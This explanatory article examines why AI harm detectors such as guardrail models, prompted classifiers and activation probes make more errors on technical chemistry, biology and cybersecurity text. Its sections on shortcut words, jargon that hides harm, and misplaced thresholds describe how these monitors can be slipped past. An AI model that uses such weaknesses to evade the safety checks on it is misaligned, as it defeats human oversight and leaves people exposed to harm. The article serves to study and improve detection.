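# Why harm detectors built on general text make more errors in chemistry, biology and cybersecurity

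## What harm detectors are and how their errors are measured

A harm detector is software that labels a text as harmful or harmless. AI companies run these detectors alongside large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, to make it harder for people to use a model to plan an attack or a fraud. The text may be a user's request or the model's answer. A detector makes an error when it passes a harmful text or flags a harmless one. The second kind of error leaves someone without help, and in chemistry, biology or cybersecurity that person may well be a student or a professional doing ordinary work.

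Developers train many of these detectors on everyday conversation. Such detectors may do worse on technical text, but this is hard to check, partly because "harm detector" can refer to several quite different systems and partly because "worse" can mean several things.

### Where a detector sits and what it works on

A detector can check the request before the main model starts to answer, check the answer as it is written or once it is complete, or use the main model's internal computations while the model processes the request. The detector's position matters for technical questions because the same request can lead to a textbook explanation or a set of instructions, and a detector that runs before the model answers has to judge the request without knowing which will follow. Test sets differ in how they label such requests. Alibaba's Qwen Team suspects in its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*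 (2025) that some label borderline requests as safe on the assumption that the answer will be safe, while others label them as harmful even if the answer would have been fine.

A guardrail model is a separate language model fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) to act as a harm detector. Examples include Meta's Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard. The main version of Qwen3Guard receives a written safety policy, a list of harm categories, the conversation and the text to judge, and generates a short verdict with a severity level and a category. Another version has an extra output layer that labels each token (a word or a piece of one) as the model being monitored produces it, so an operator can stop an answer partway through.

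A prompted classifier is a general language model asked, in plain words, whether a text is harmful. It needs no special training. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used this method in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, attaching each request to a fixed set of instructions and reading the verdict from the model's reply. Such a classifier can draw on everything a large model has learned, including chemistry, but checking all traffic with a model as capable as the main one could double the running cost.

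An activation probe is much smaller. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, the activation. The simplest probe multiplies each activation x by a list of learned weights w and averages over the n tokens:

score = (1/n) Σ w·x

The probe then adds a constant, maps the result to a number between 0 and 1, and classifies the input as harmful if that number is above a threshold. Because the main model computes the activations anyway, the probe needs almost no extra computation.

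*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) compared probes, fine-tuned models and prompted models on the same data, testing how well they detected "high-stakes" conversations, a broader category than harmful ones. The probes roughly matched medium-sized language models while using about a millionth of the computation. But when each detector was set to flag only 1 per cent of the low-stakes texts, the best probe caught 43 per cent of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55 per cent. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither probes nor most of the language models were suitable for use on their own where a false alarm would directly affect a user. Developers can also use different types of detector in sequence. In the work on Gemini, the probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8 per cent of requests to a prompted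 classifier. Together they made fewer errors than either did alone, though the error bars were wide.

A researcher who counts refusals may be measuring the model's training, a harm detector, or both. A model can decline to answer because its developer trained it to, even if the system has no detector. This behaviour varies with the training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares models trained to refuse with models trained to keep the content of their answers safe, and the second kind were more helpful across harm categories and no less safe. A refusal can also come from outside the model. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a documentation page for programmers who use its Claude models, describes how a response ends with the status "refusal" when a separate classifier intervenes.

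An exchange can be harmless even if the model didn't help the user. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), which describes a guardrail model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the example of a programmer who asks how to "kill" a Python process, meaning how to stop a running program. The model may explain the command or decline to discuss violence. Both answers are harmless, but only the explanation helps the programmer. Rao and colleagues therefore had annotators label harm and refusal separately.

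### General training data and harm categories

Rao and colleagues report that WildGuard, a general guardrail model, was trained on 86,759 items. Only 1,888 are requests from real conversations between users and chatbots. Another 9,491 come from older safety collections for which human annotators wrote the requests. The remaining 75,000 or so, 87 per cent, are synthetic, meaning that language models wrote the requests, the answers or both. The harm labels on the real conversations came from OpenAI's moderation service, itself a general harm detector, so WildGuard could have learned any errors that service makes on technical text.

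Qwen3Guard, a more recent example, uses a similar method with more data: 1.19 million samples, some labelled by people and some synthetic. The Qwen Team divided its safety policy into fine categories, collected a few seed requests for each, and had language models write more, often around a chosen keyword. To keep the detector from treating a verb like "make" as a danger sign, the team paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same form, such as a question about making a bomb and a question about making a cake. A harmless text that closely resembles a harmful one is called a hard negative. A detector could learn to tell these two questions apart perfectly using everyday knowledge, without learning anything about laboratory work.

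Several Qwen models then voted on the labels for unlabelled texts. A guardrail model's strictness also depends partly on the mix of examples in its training set. When the team doubled the proportion of safe examples, the trained model began to pass some borderline requests that it had previously flagged.

The policy has nine categories: violence; non-violent illegal acts; sexual content; personal information; suicide and self-harm; unethical acts; politically sensitive falsehoods; copyright violation; and, for requests only, attempts to override a model's instructions. Hacking appears under non-violent illegal acts, beside theft and unauthorised drug production. Weapons fall under violence. No category names chemistry or biology. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), also from Alibaba, describes a guardrail model with 28 categories in nine groups, one of them for cybersecurity, but it puts irresponsible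 genetic engineering under "science ethics", with human cloning. Without a category for chemistry or biology, a developer who fills the categories one at a time has no particular reason to check whether either subject has enough examples or enough hard negatives. The training data may still cover these subjects, since a request about a chemical weapon can be classed under weapons.

### Counting the errors

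In a hypothetical example, a detector classifies 100 requests, of which people have labelled 20 as harmful and 80 as harmless.

| | Detector flags | Detector passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless requests | 8 | 72 | 80 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the detector flags (8 of 80, or 10 per cent). The miss rate, which many papers call the false negative rate, is the share of harmful texts that it passes (4 of 20, or 20 per cent). Recall is the share of harmful texts that it flags (16 of 20, or 80 per cent), so recall and the miss rate add up to 100 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful (16 of 24, or 67 per cent).

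Researchers often want a single number, and most papers on guardrail models give F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The detector in the table has an F1 of 0.73. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of 18 guardrail models, uses F1 as its main measure of correct judgement and defines the false positive and miss rates as above. F1 depends on the base rate, the share of all texts that are really harmful, which is a weakness when comparing subjects. Harmful requests make up 57 per cent of those in TRACE, so a useless detector that flagged every request would get an F1 of about 0.73, the same as the fairly good detector in the table.

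Youden's J avoids this problem. It is the share of harmful cases flagged minus the share of harmless cases flagged, so the detector in the table gets 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. A detector that flags everything or nothing gets 0. J gives equal weight to a percentage point of missed harm and a percentage point of false alarms, but an operator may consider one worse than the other. Kramár and colleagues, for instance, chose thresholds with a formula that gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

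All of these figures depend on the accuracy of the labels used to calculate them. When three annotators independently judged the WildGuard test requests, their agreement on harm was 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those requests were general text, which people can understand without specialist training.

### Three proposed causes

The simplest explanation for extra errors on technical text is vocabulary. In many ordinary chemical reactions, an electron-rich molecule forms a bond with an electron-poor atom, a step called "nucleophilic attack". A detector may flag this phrase if "attack" appears mostly in threats in its training data. For the same reason, it can miss a dangerous request whose terms hardly occur in that data.

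Another explanation is that the harm depends on context that the detector doesn't have or doesn't use. For example, "How do I shut it down remotely?" is routine when the earlier messages are about the user's own home server, but without those messages the machine could be anyone's. The question contains no technical words, so a dictionary of computing terms wouldn't show whose machine it is.

The last possible cause is that the detector lacks expert knowledge. For example, a short passage might give the salts, acidity and temperature for storing a protein sample. Its words are plain and the passage is complete, but most readers couldn't say what it is for, while a biochemist would recognise a standard storage recipe at once. In *EXPGUARD*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) attribute detectors' errors in finance, medicine and law to both missing expert knowledge and jargon.

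The explanations overlap, since knowing what "nucleophilic" means already takes some expertise, but they predict different results. If vocabulary causes the error, paraphrasing the request in plain words should remove it. If missing context causes it, supplying the earlier messages should remove it. If the detector lacks specialist knowledge, neither change should help, and the error should go away only when the detector has that knowledge, for example through training on cases that specialists have labelled.

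Kramár and colleagues also note that harmful cybersecurity requests closely resemble valuable defensive ones, and somewhat resemble everyday coding questions. Even a detector with perfect vocabulary, full context and an expert's knowledge could not reliably distinguish some of these requests, because the difference lies in what the person means to do.

### What would count as degradation

A detector "degrades" on technical text if it does worse there than on general text at the same threshold. Doing worse may mean a higher false positive rate, a higher miss rate or both. Suppose the detector in the table is run on 100 technical requests, again 20 of them harmful, and flags 12 of the harmful ones and 4 of the harmless. Its false positive rate has halved to 5 per cent, which would look like an improvement if a study reported only that figure, but its miss rate has doubled to 40 per cent and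 J has dropped from 0.70 to 0.55.

The threshold has to stay fixed when a detector is tested on a new domain, because adjusting it can hide most of the drop in performance. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, applied several detectors to cases about data protection, health care, finance and platform rules. Qwen3Guard reached an F1 of just 0.158 at its built-in threshold, but 0.804 with a new threshold set from a small number of labelled examples. The model already ranked violations above permissible cases fairly well, but its built-in threshold was in the wrong place for these cases. A probe had the same problem, with false positive rates of 77 to 94 per cent when its threshold was carried over from other domains. These cases involved breaches of written rules, which Qwen3Guard was never built to find, so the size of the difference is weak evidence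 about chemistry. But in chemistry too, a researcher who tunes the threshold can report a much higher score than an operator would get with the default settings.

A fair comparison must also keep the detector in the same position, checking either the user's request or the model's answer. When Sadhu and colleagues gave WildGuard the same cases as a model's answer instead of a user's request, it ranked them noticeably better.

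Labels are harder to hold constant across test sets. Qwen3Guard has a middle verdict, "controversial", which an operator can count as harmful or harmless. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* tests both options on two general test sets, Aegis and OpenAI's moderation set. When "controversial" counts as harmful, the largest model's F1 is 0.91 on Aegis and 0.69 on OpenAI's set. When it counts as harmless, the scores are 0.76 and 0.81. Two groups of annotators can produce a gap of twenty points just by using different thresholds for harm, so anyone comparing general with technical text has to rule out this cause before attributing a gap to the subject matter.

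Detectors sometimes score higher on technical text than on everyday talk. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 detectors, most of them general, on eight domains. Seventeen had a higher F1 on cybersecurity than on any of the three social media sets, the benchmark's closest material to everyday talk. But on code generation, where the harms include insecure programming patterns, 15 scored lower than on social media messages. The larger version of Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.61 on messages, 0.82 on cybersecurity and 0.14 on code. Each domain had its own rules and examples, so some of these differences may reflect how blatant the harmful items were, since a request that openly asks for malware is easy to catch even when its subject is technical.

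## What statistical theory predicts when a detector changes domain

When a detector trained on everyday conversation is used to judge laboratory or security questions, its inputs differ from its training data. Statisticians call this distribution shift and have studied it in applications such as spam filters and product reviews. Their theory distinguishes losses of accuracy that more training could repair from those that no training could, but it can't predict how much accuracy a particular detector will lose.

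### Three kinds of shift

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, sort shifts by what changes between training and use.

Under covariate shift, the texts change but the correct label for any given text stays the same. This happens when a detector trained on chat starts to receive questions about reaction mechanisms. The vocabulary explanation describes a covariate shift, and so does the explanation from missing expert knowledge. A storage recipe for a protein is harmless wherever it appears, but a detector trained without such recipes had no chance to learn that. Covariate shift doesn't always make a detector worse, since one that labeled every possible text correctly would do so in any field. As *Shift Happens* (2021) points out, it hurts classifiers that fall short of the best possible rule.

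Under prior probability shift, the share of harmful texts changes, but the distribution of texts within each class does not. None of the three proposed causes corresponds to this. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate, false positive rate and Youden's J stay the same, but precision can fall sharply. The best threshold also changes. In an example from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, one class makes up half the training items and 80 per cent of the test items, and the boundary from training is no longer the best one. For harm detectors, the share of harmful requests probably falls instead, from over half in test sets like TRACE to a very small fraction in live traffic.

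Under concept shift, the same text has a different label in the new domain. This is the explanation from context, but whether a case counts as concept shift depends on what the detector receives. If the input includes the earlier messages and the user's job, a penetration tester's question and a burglar's are different inputs, and the rule that connects input to label may never have changed. If the detector receives only the sentence, the label changes and nothing in the input explains why. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call concept shift the hardest of the three kinds of shift, and they considered cases where the inputs and the labelling rule both change impossible to solve at the time. A move from chat to cybersecurity probably changes both. Their pessimism applies most when there are no labels from the new field, since such labels would show the change in the rule.

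### A limit on the error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the error a classifier can make outside the domain it was trained on. Leaving out a correction for finite samples, it reads:

error in new domain ≤ error in old domain + ½d + λ

The old-domain error is what a developer measures on an ordinary test set.

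The distance d depends on the rules that the detector could have learned. Any two of these rules disagree on some fraction of texts from the old domain and some fraction of texts from the new one. Half of d is the largest gap between those two fractions for any pair. For example, one rule might flag every text with the word "attack", and another might flag it only when the target is a person. The two would disagree often in organic chemistry but seldom in chat, so training on chat does little to determine which one the detector learns.

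The last term, λ (lambda), is the old-domain error plus the new-domain error of the best single rule for both domains.

The proof compares the trained detector with that best single rule. In the new domain, the detector can be wrong only where the best rule is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most ½d higher in the new domain than in the old one. In the old domain, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong. Combining these bounds gives the three terms.

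A developer can estimate the distance without harm labels by training a classifier to tell chat text from chemistry text. The more easily the classifier separates them, the further apart the domains are, although this estimate is lower than the true distance. Estimating λ requires harm labels from the new domain, and Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough of those wouldn't need to adapt an old classifier.

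The researchers tested the theory on Amazon reviews. They trained classifiers to tell praise from complaint in reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchenware, then tested them on reviews of clothing. Vocabulary differs a great deal between products, but a single rule that counts positive words for a product and negative words against it should work for all of them, and the researchers found λ small enough to ignore. Classifiers trained on products more distant from clothing made more errors. This is close to a pure vocabulary problem, and harm detection may not behave the same way.

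The formula gives an upper limit on the error, and that limit is often high. With books or DVDs as the training domain, the estimated distance alone was well above ½, the error rate of a coin toss. So a large distance doesn't prove that a detector will fail, and the theory is consistent with the POLY-GUARD results in which general detectors did better on cybersecurity than on social media. The formula also counts errors over all texts together. If 10 requests in 100,000 are harmful, a detector that passes everything has an error of 0.01 per cent, so the formula is informative about missed harm only when applied to a sample with many harmful texts.

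### When "exploit" changes sides

In chat, "exploit" often refers to taking advantage of a person. In security work, it usually means code that uses a software flaw, and people routinely write it in bug reports. As an invented example, suppose half the texts in each domain are harmful. In chat, the word appears in 45% of harmful texts and 5% of harmless ones. In security texts, it appears in 5% of harmful texts and 45% of harmless ones.

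Suppose a crude detector can check only whether the word is present. If it flags every text with the word, it gets 30 per cent of chat texts and 70 per cent of security texts wrong. If it flags every text without the word, the figures are 70 and 30. If it flags everything or nothing, it gets half the texts in each domain wrong. The two errors always add up to 100 per cent, so λ is 1. But the word appears in a quarter of the texts in each domain, so the distance is zero, and a developer who measured only the distance would get no warning of these errors.

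A detector that uses the rest of the sentence can do better. It could flag "exploit" near a mention of an elderly relative and pass it near a version number, so its λ may be small. λ grows when the two fields use a word differently and the detector can't tell the uses apart, either because it lacks the information needed to interpret the clues or because the text contains none.

Engineers sometimes try to shrink the distance between domains by training a classifier's internal features until texts from both look alike. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where this ruins a perfect classifier. Inputs are points on a line. In the old domain they lie between −1 and 0, and those above −½ are positive. In the new domain they lie between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ are positive. The rule "positive between −½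 and 1½" makes no mistakes in either. If the features shift the old domain up by 1 and the new domain down by 1, both lie between 0 and 1, but the old domain's positives are above ½ and the new domain's are below it. Any answer that is right for a point in one domain is then wrong for the same point in the other, so λ rises from 0 to 1.

A harm detector may need the signs that a text comes from security work to determine what "exploit" means. Similarly, rewriting a technical request in everyday words could prevent a false alarm caused by jargon but also remove evidence that the request is professional. An experiment on paraphrases needs to measure both effects.

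Alignment works even worse when the two domains have different shares of harmful texts. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proves that closer alignment of the features then raises the minimum joint error. This is because a detector flags the same share of texts in both domains if their features are indistinguishable. For example, a detector that is perfect on training data with 50 per cent harmful texts would flag 50 per cent of texts in a field where only 5 per cent are harmful, so at least 45 per cent of all texts there would be false alarms.

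### Shortcuts

The formula allows for a bad rule but doesn't explain why training would produce one. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) suggests that models learn shortcuts, which it defines as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under different conditions. For example, image classifiers recognised cows as long as the cows stood on grass. A pneumonia classifier did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to rely on how common pneumonia was there.

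A test set drawn from the same source as the training data can't expose a shortcut, since it contains the same coincidences. Geirhos and colleagues argue that larger datasets don't eliminate shortcuts either. Many shortcuts reflect real regularities, such as cows mostly standing on grass.

Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for shortcuts in general guardrail models. They ranked the words in WildGuard's training data by how strongly each was associated with one label. The five strongest signs of a harmless request were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Harmless requests in that data tend to be questions and harmful ones tend to be commands, such as an order to write a post shaming a teenager. Programmers and analysts often give chatbots commands, so a detector may flag a harmless "write a script" because of its grammar, whatever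 technical words it contains.

To see how much WildGuard depended on such words, the researchers shuffled the words in each request to destroy its meaning, ran the detector on the shuffled version, and subtracted part of that score from the original one. With the largest correction for harm-linked words, average precision over six test sets rose from 69.2 to 75.0 per cent, while recall fell from 93.6 to 86.3. The same correction for safe-linked words raised recall to 95.0 and lowered precision to 65.1. The words were therefore partly informative and partly misleading, and correcting for them also made some correct decisions wrong. The six sets contained mostly general requests, so the figures don't measure how much worse the problem is on technical text.

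When a word's association with harm breaks down in a new domain, a detector that relies on it can both miss more harmful texts and wrongly flag more harmless ones. In the invented example, a detector that flags "exploit" catches 45 per cent of harmful chat texts and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. On security texts, it catches 5 per cent of harmful texts and wrongly flags 45 per cent of harmless ones, so J (the first rate minus the second) falls from 0.40 to −0.40. Moving a detector's threshold instead lowers one error rate while raising the other. If a study reports both rates, readers can therefore distinguish a failed association from a stricter threshold.

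Activation probes may depend on words even more heavily. *The Illusion of Intent* tested probes for malicious requests using AUROC, the chance that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing). AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed the most predictive words. A probe that had only lost its information should score near 0.5, but these ranked almost every pair backwards, perhaps because the remaining words pointed the wrong way. The drop shows that the probes depended on particular words, but its size may be due as much to the method of removal as to the probes.

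Detectors can avoid the most obvious shortcuts, such as reacting to alarming words. XSTest is a set of requests that tests for this, including a student's question about how not to "bomb" a test. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a guardrail model that wrongly flagged only 4 per cent of the harmless requests in XSTest, without having trained on the set. But any fluent reader of English understands "bomb a test", so a low error rate on XSTest is weak evidence that the same detector would correctly handle a chemistry term such as "nucleophilic attack".

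### What rare harm does to precision

Now suppose an operator receives 100,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and a detector catches 9 of them. The figures are illustrative.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Harmful requests caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | about 300 | 9 | about 3% |
| 14% | about 14,000 | 9 | about 0.06% |

The detector catches the same share of harm in both rows. At the lower false positive rate, a reviewer would read about 34 flagged requests for each harmful one. At the higher rate, the reviewer would read over 1,500, and if the system blocks automatically, about 14,000 people would go without an answer. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009 per cent.

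*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes the same argument about software that watches computer networks for break-ins. It assumes 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a system caught both intrusions but also raised 100 false alarms a day, only about 2 per cent of its alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that people would by then ignore them. Catching more intrusions does little to raise that percentage. With a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, 66 per cent of alarms would be real if the system caught every intrusion, and 58 per cent if it caught 70 per cent of them.

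Precision, like F1, is therefore a poor measure for comparing fields. If 1 per cent of the requests to a security service were harmful, the precision of the detector in the first row would rise from about 3 to about 75 per cent. For missed harm, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes a similar correction, which multiplies the share of a category's harmful requests that a model answers by how common that category is in real conversations.

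Average accuracy can also hide how a detector performs at the settings operators need. According to *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), these often require a false positive rate below 1 per cent. In that study, letting a detector reason in words before its verdict raised overall accuracy. But at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, one fine-tuned safety classifier caught 40.0 per cent of harmful texts without reasoning and 13.8 per cent with it.

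### When the text doesn't contain the answer

Kramár and colleagues observe that attackers and defenders can send very similar requests. When the requests are identical, a detector that receives only the text cannot avoid errors. Suppose 100 people send the same text and 20 of them are attackers. The detector cannot tell the copies apart, so it misclassifies 20 if it passes them all and 80 if it flags them all. If it flags each copy with probability p, its expected error rate is 0.2 + 0.6p, which is lowest when p is zero. Its expected error rate is therefore at least 20 per cent, however well it was trained. Ben-David and colleagues allow for such cases by letting a text's label be a fraction, here 0.2.

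The detector does even worse when measured by J. It can't tell the copies apart, so it flags the same share of the attackers' copies as of everyone else's, and J is 0 however many of the copies come from attackers.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a paper on guardrails for AI agents, proves the result for evenly matched pairs. If the visible text omits the fact that decides whether an action is permitted, expected accuracy is exactly one half. In its examples, the two cases in each pair have the same task and reply but opposite permissions, which the text doesn't show. The proof no longer applies once the detector's input includes the permission. If 72 of the 80 legitimate users but only 1 of the 20 attackers had accounts that an operator had verified as belonging to security firms, a detector could pass the verified accounts and flag the others. It would then be wrong about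 9 copies instead of 20, and J would be 0.85. An unverified statement in the request ("I'm authorised to test this") helps only to the extent that attackers make it less often than legitimate users do.

It is hard to say how often real requests are ambiguous in this way. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026) collected 150 cybersecurity requests on which three experts agreed, and 50 are ambiguous because the capability is dual-use or because the authorisation, target or setting is incomplete. The paper selected candidates to cover both clear and ambiguous cases, so a third is not an estimate for ordinary traffic. Other test sets exclude such requests. For *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of activation probes, reviewers labelled what a request asked for and ignored what its sender might privately intend. They marked a request as uncertain if they couldn't determine the action, the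 target, the authorisation or the likely effect. Excluding unclear requests makes the labels cleaner, but a detector will score better on the remaining items than on traffic that includes the unclear ones.

### What each remedy should and should not fix

Apart from paraphrasing requests, a developer could try three changes to find out which cause is at work.

| Cause of the errors | More labelled text from the field | A model that knows the field | More information about the user or conversation |
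|---|---|---|---|
| Technical vocabulary | Fixes them | Fixes them | No effect |
| Missing expert knowledge | Fixes them if specialists supply the labels | Fixes them | Little effect |
| Missing context | Trades one kind of error for the other | Little effect | Fixes them if the detector uses it |

Labelled text from the field can overcome both the distance and λ. Ben-David and colleagues show that the old domain matters less as the weight on new-domain examples grows. In one illustration, with settings close to those of their review classifiers, about 3,130 labelled examples from the new domain were enough to make any amount of old data a hindrance. That number depends on the size of the classifier and wouldn't carry over to a guardrail model with billions of parameters. The error that remains in the limit is that of the best rule for the new domain alone, which includes the 20 wrong copies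 in 100.

So field data should help least with errors of context, though it can appear to help a lot. A detector trained on logs from a service for security professionals would learn that "exploit" is usually harmless and pass nearly everything that contains the word. Its false positive rate would fall, but its miss rate would rise, and J would still be 0 on identical texts.

Errors caused by unfamiliar vocabulary and errors caused by a lack of expert knowledge are harder to tell apart, because the table lists nearly the same predictions for both. One way to separate them is to train the detector on data labelled by non-specialists. A non-specialist with a dictionary can label a request that is difficult only because of its terms, so this training should fix vocabulary errors. It shouldn't fix errors caused by a lack of expert knowledge, and might entrench them, because the detector would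 learn the labellers' mistakes.

A larger or more specialised model should help with both, but it usually differs from the old one in more than its knowledge of chemistry. It may also follow a written policy more closely or use long conversations better. A detector that loses track of facts in a long conversation makes errors of context even though it received the context. A fair test would give the two models the same short requests and set both to the same false positive rate. If the model with more knowledge misses as many harmful requests as the old one, and specialists who see only the same text can't agree on them either, lack of knowledge is unlikely to be the problem.

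## Benchmarks that compare general and specialist text

The most direct way to test whether detectors do worse on specialist text is to run the same detectors, at the same settings, on general test sets and a specialist one. ExpGuard (Choi et al., ICLR 2026) did this with 11 existing detectors, but its specialist fields are finance, medicine and law, so it is evidence about chemistry, biology and cybersecurity only by analogy. Two other benchmarks, PolyGuard and SOSBench, cover those fields but compare them with general text less directly.

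### Harm hidden in a trade term

Choi and colleagues argue that a general detector could let through a request to "list methods to obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations", because it probably wouldn't recognise the financial meaning of "haircut". In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's assigned value to allow for risk, so the user is asking for ways to make a risky asset look safer than it is.

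To produce many requests of this kind, the researchers collected about 766,000 page titles from Wikipedia's finance, healthcare and law categories. They removed people, organisations and places, had GPT-4o (an OpenAI model) pick out terms that could feature in harmful instructions, and kept those that at least two of three annotators approved. This left 2,646 terms (989 financial, 1,012 medical and 645 legal). GPT-4o then wrote harmful requests around each term, using its Wikipedia summary. For the short requests, the researchers told it to avoid openly harmful words and use as much specialist vocabulary as possible. For the harmless requests, GPT-4o instead turned Wikipedia articles into educational questions.

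Three language models from different companies then labelled each item as harmless or as belonging to one of 13 harm categories. The researchers kept an item only if at least two of the models agreed on a label and it matched the kind of request they had asked GPT-4o for. They added general requests from real conversations and older safety collections. The full dataset has 58,928 prompts, with 56,653 for training and 2,275 for the specialist test (964 financial, 771 medical and 540 legal).

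Bank employees, who were also co-authors, checked the financial labels in the test. Their agreement with the language models was 0.89 out of 1 for requests and 0.98 for answers. They could see the models' labels as they worked, which may have raised the agreement. No specialists checked the medical or legal labels. The medical labels are probably the least reliable, since all three language models chose the same category for only 50 per cent of the medical items, compared with 76 per cent of the financial ones.

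### Scores on general and specialist requests

The table gives each detector's average F1 on six public test sets and its F1 on the specialist test, on a scale from 0 to 100. Both scores are for requests only. ShieldGemma is a guardrail model from Google. Aegis-Guard, from NVIDIA, comes in a defensive version that treats borderline requests as harmful and a permissive one that treats them as harmless.

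| Detector | Public sets | Specialist test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 36.7 | 0.5 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 48.1 | 14.1 |
| ShieldGemma | 68.4 | 17.3 |
| Llama Guard | 69.7 | 59.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78.9 | 71.1 |
| Aegis-Guard, permissive | 75.1 | 70.5 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 75.5 | 75.5 |
| WildGuard | 84.2 | 84.4 |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive | 75.5 | 82.9 |
| ExpGuard | 85.7 | 93.3 |

Eight of the 11 existing detectors scored lower on specialist requests than on general ones, two stayed level and one gained 7 points. Among the eight were two older toxicity filters, Detoxify and Perspective, which fell from around 30 to below 1.

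The scores near zero probably have little to do with technical vocabulary. OpenAI Moderation scored 79.0 on the set that OpenAI published for testing moderation tools, which covers sexual content, hate, violence, harassment and self-harm. Few requests about tax evasion or forged medical records would fall under any of these categories. The tool scored only 12.1 on WildGuard's general test and 9.6 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests mostly in plain English. It therefore misses most harm outside its own categories even when requests contain no technical terms.

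The share of harmful messages in each test also affects the comparison. HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so a detector can't raise a false alarm on it. ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, contains mostly harmless ones, so false alarms lower F1 more. WildGuard caught 91 per cent of the harmful messages there and wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of the harmless ones, but its F1 was only 70.7, which implies that about one message in eight was harmful. The same calculation implies that a little over half of the requests in the specialist test were harmful. With that share of harmful messages, WildGuard's F1 on ToxicChat would have been about 92. A detector that flagged every request in the specialist test would get an F1 of about 71, the same as Llama Guard 3.

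The error rates are more informative. The next table gives their unweighted averages across the five public sets that contain harmless requests, then the rates on the specialist test, with Youden's J for each.

| Detector | Miss rate (%) | False positive rate (%) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 34.7 → 89.6 | 9.4 → 0.1 | 0.56 → 0.10 |
| Llama Guard | 38.6 → 58.8 | 7.4 → 1.4 | 0.54 → 0.40 |
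| Llama Guard 3 | 31.7 → 41.8 | 5.6 → 9.3 | 0.63 → 0.49 |
| Aegis-Guard, permissive | 26.5 → 47.5 | 12.8 → 1.3 | 0.61 → 0.51 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 36.1 → 26.9 | 5.9 → 25.2 | 0.58 → 0.48 |
| WildGuard | 9.0 → 24.7 | 17.6 → 3.2 | 0.73 → 0.72 |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive | 12.3 → 21.9 | 27.9 → 6.7 | 0.60 → 0.71 |
| ExpGuard | 9.6 → 10.5 | 14.8 → 2.4 | 0.76 → 0.87 |

WildGuard's F1 hardly changed, but it missed almost three times as large a share of harmful requests on the specialist test. Including HarmBench makes its public miss rate 7.7 per cent and the increase larger still. Its false positive rate fell by more than four-fifths. Llama Guard 2 had exactly the same F1 on both kinds of text, yet its J fell by 0.10 because it flagged four times as many harmless requests. False alarms have little effect on F1 when more than half the items are harmful. By J, five of the seven existing guardrail models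 did worse on specialist requests, WildGuard did about the same and the defensive Aegis-Guard did better.

### A misplaced threshold or a real loss

Most of these models flagged fewer requests of both kinds on the specialist test, which could result from a misplaced threshold. Llama Guard 3 differed because both of its error rates went up.

Choi and colleagues also tested the detectors after resetting the threshold on each test set so that each detector flagged 5 per cent of harmless requests. ShieldGemma then caught 54.8 per cent of the harmful specialist requests, up from 10.4 per cent at its default threshold. On the public sets, it caught 61.2 per cent at the same false positive rate. So ShieldGemma could still rank specialist requests by harm nearly as well as general ones, and most of the drop in its detection rate on specialist requests came from the default threshold.

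Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 lost more of their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. At a false positive rate of 5 per cent, Llama Guard 2 caught 35.3 per cent of harmful specialist requests, against 62.9 per cent on public sets, and Llama Guard 3 caught 50.6 per cent, against 67.6 per cent. WildGuard caught more on specialist text (78.2 per cent) than on public sets (66.7 per cent), as did the original Llama Guard and both versions of Aegis-Guard.

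These four models probably have low false positive rates in ExpGuard because the harmless specialist requests are easy, not because the models understand finance and law better than everyday talk. The requests are questions based on encyclopaedia articles, such as how to classify a perpetual bond in financial statements. Several public sets, including XSTest, contain harder cases. On the Aegis test set, WildGuard flagged 41 per cent of the harmless requests. Bankers and lawyers presumably ask chatbots for things that look more suspicious, such as how a particular kind of fraud works, so the low rates in ExpGuard are weak evidence about how often professionals would be blocked.

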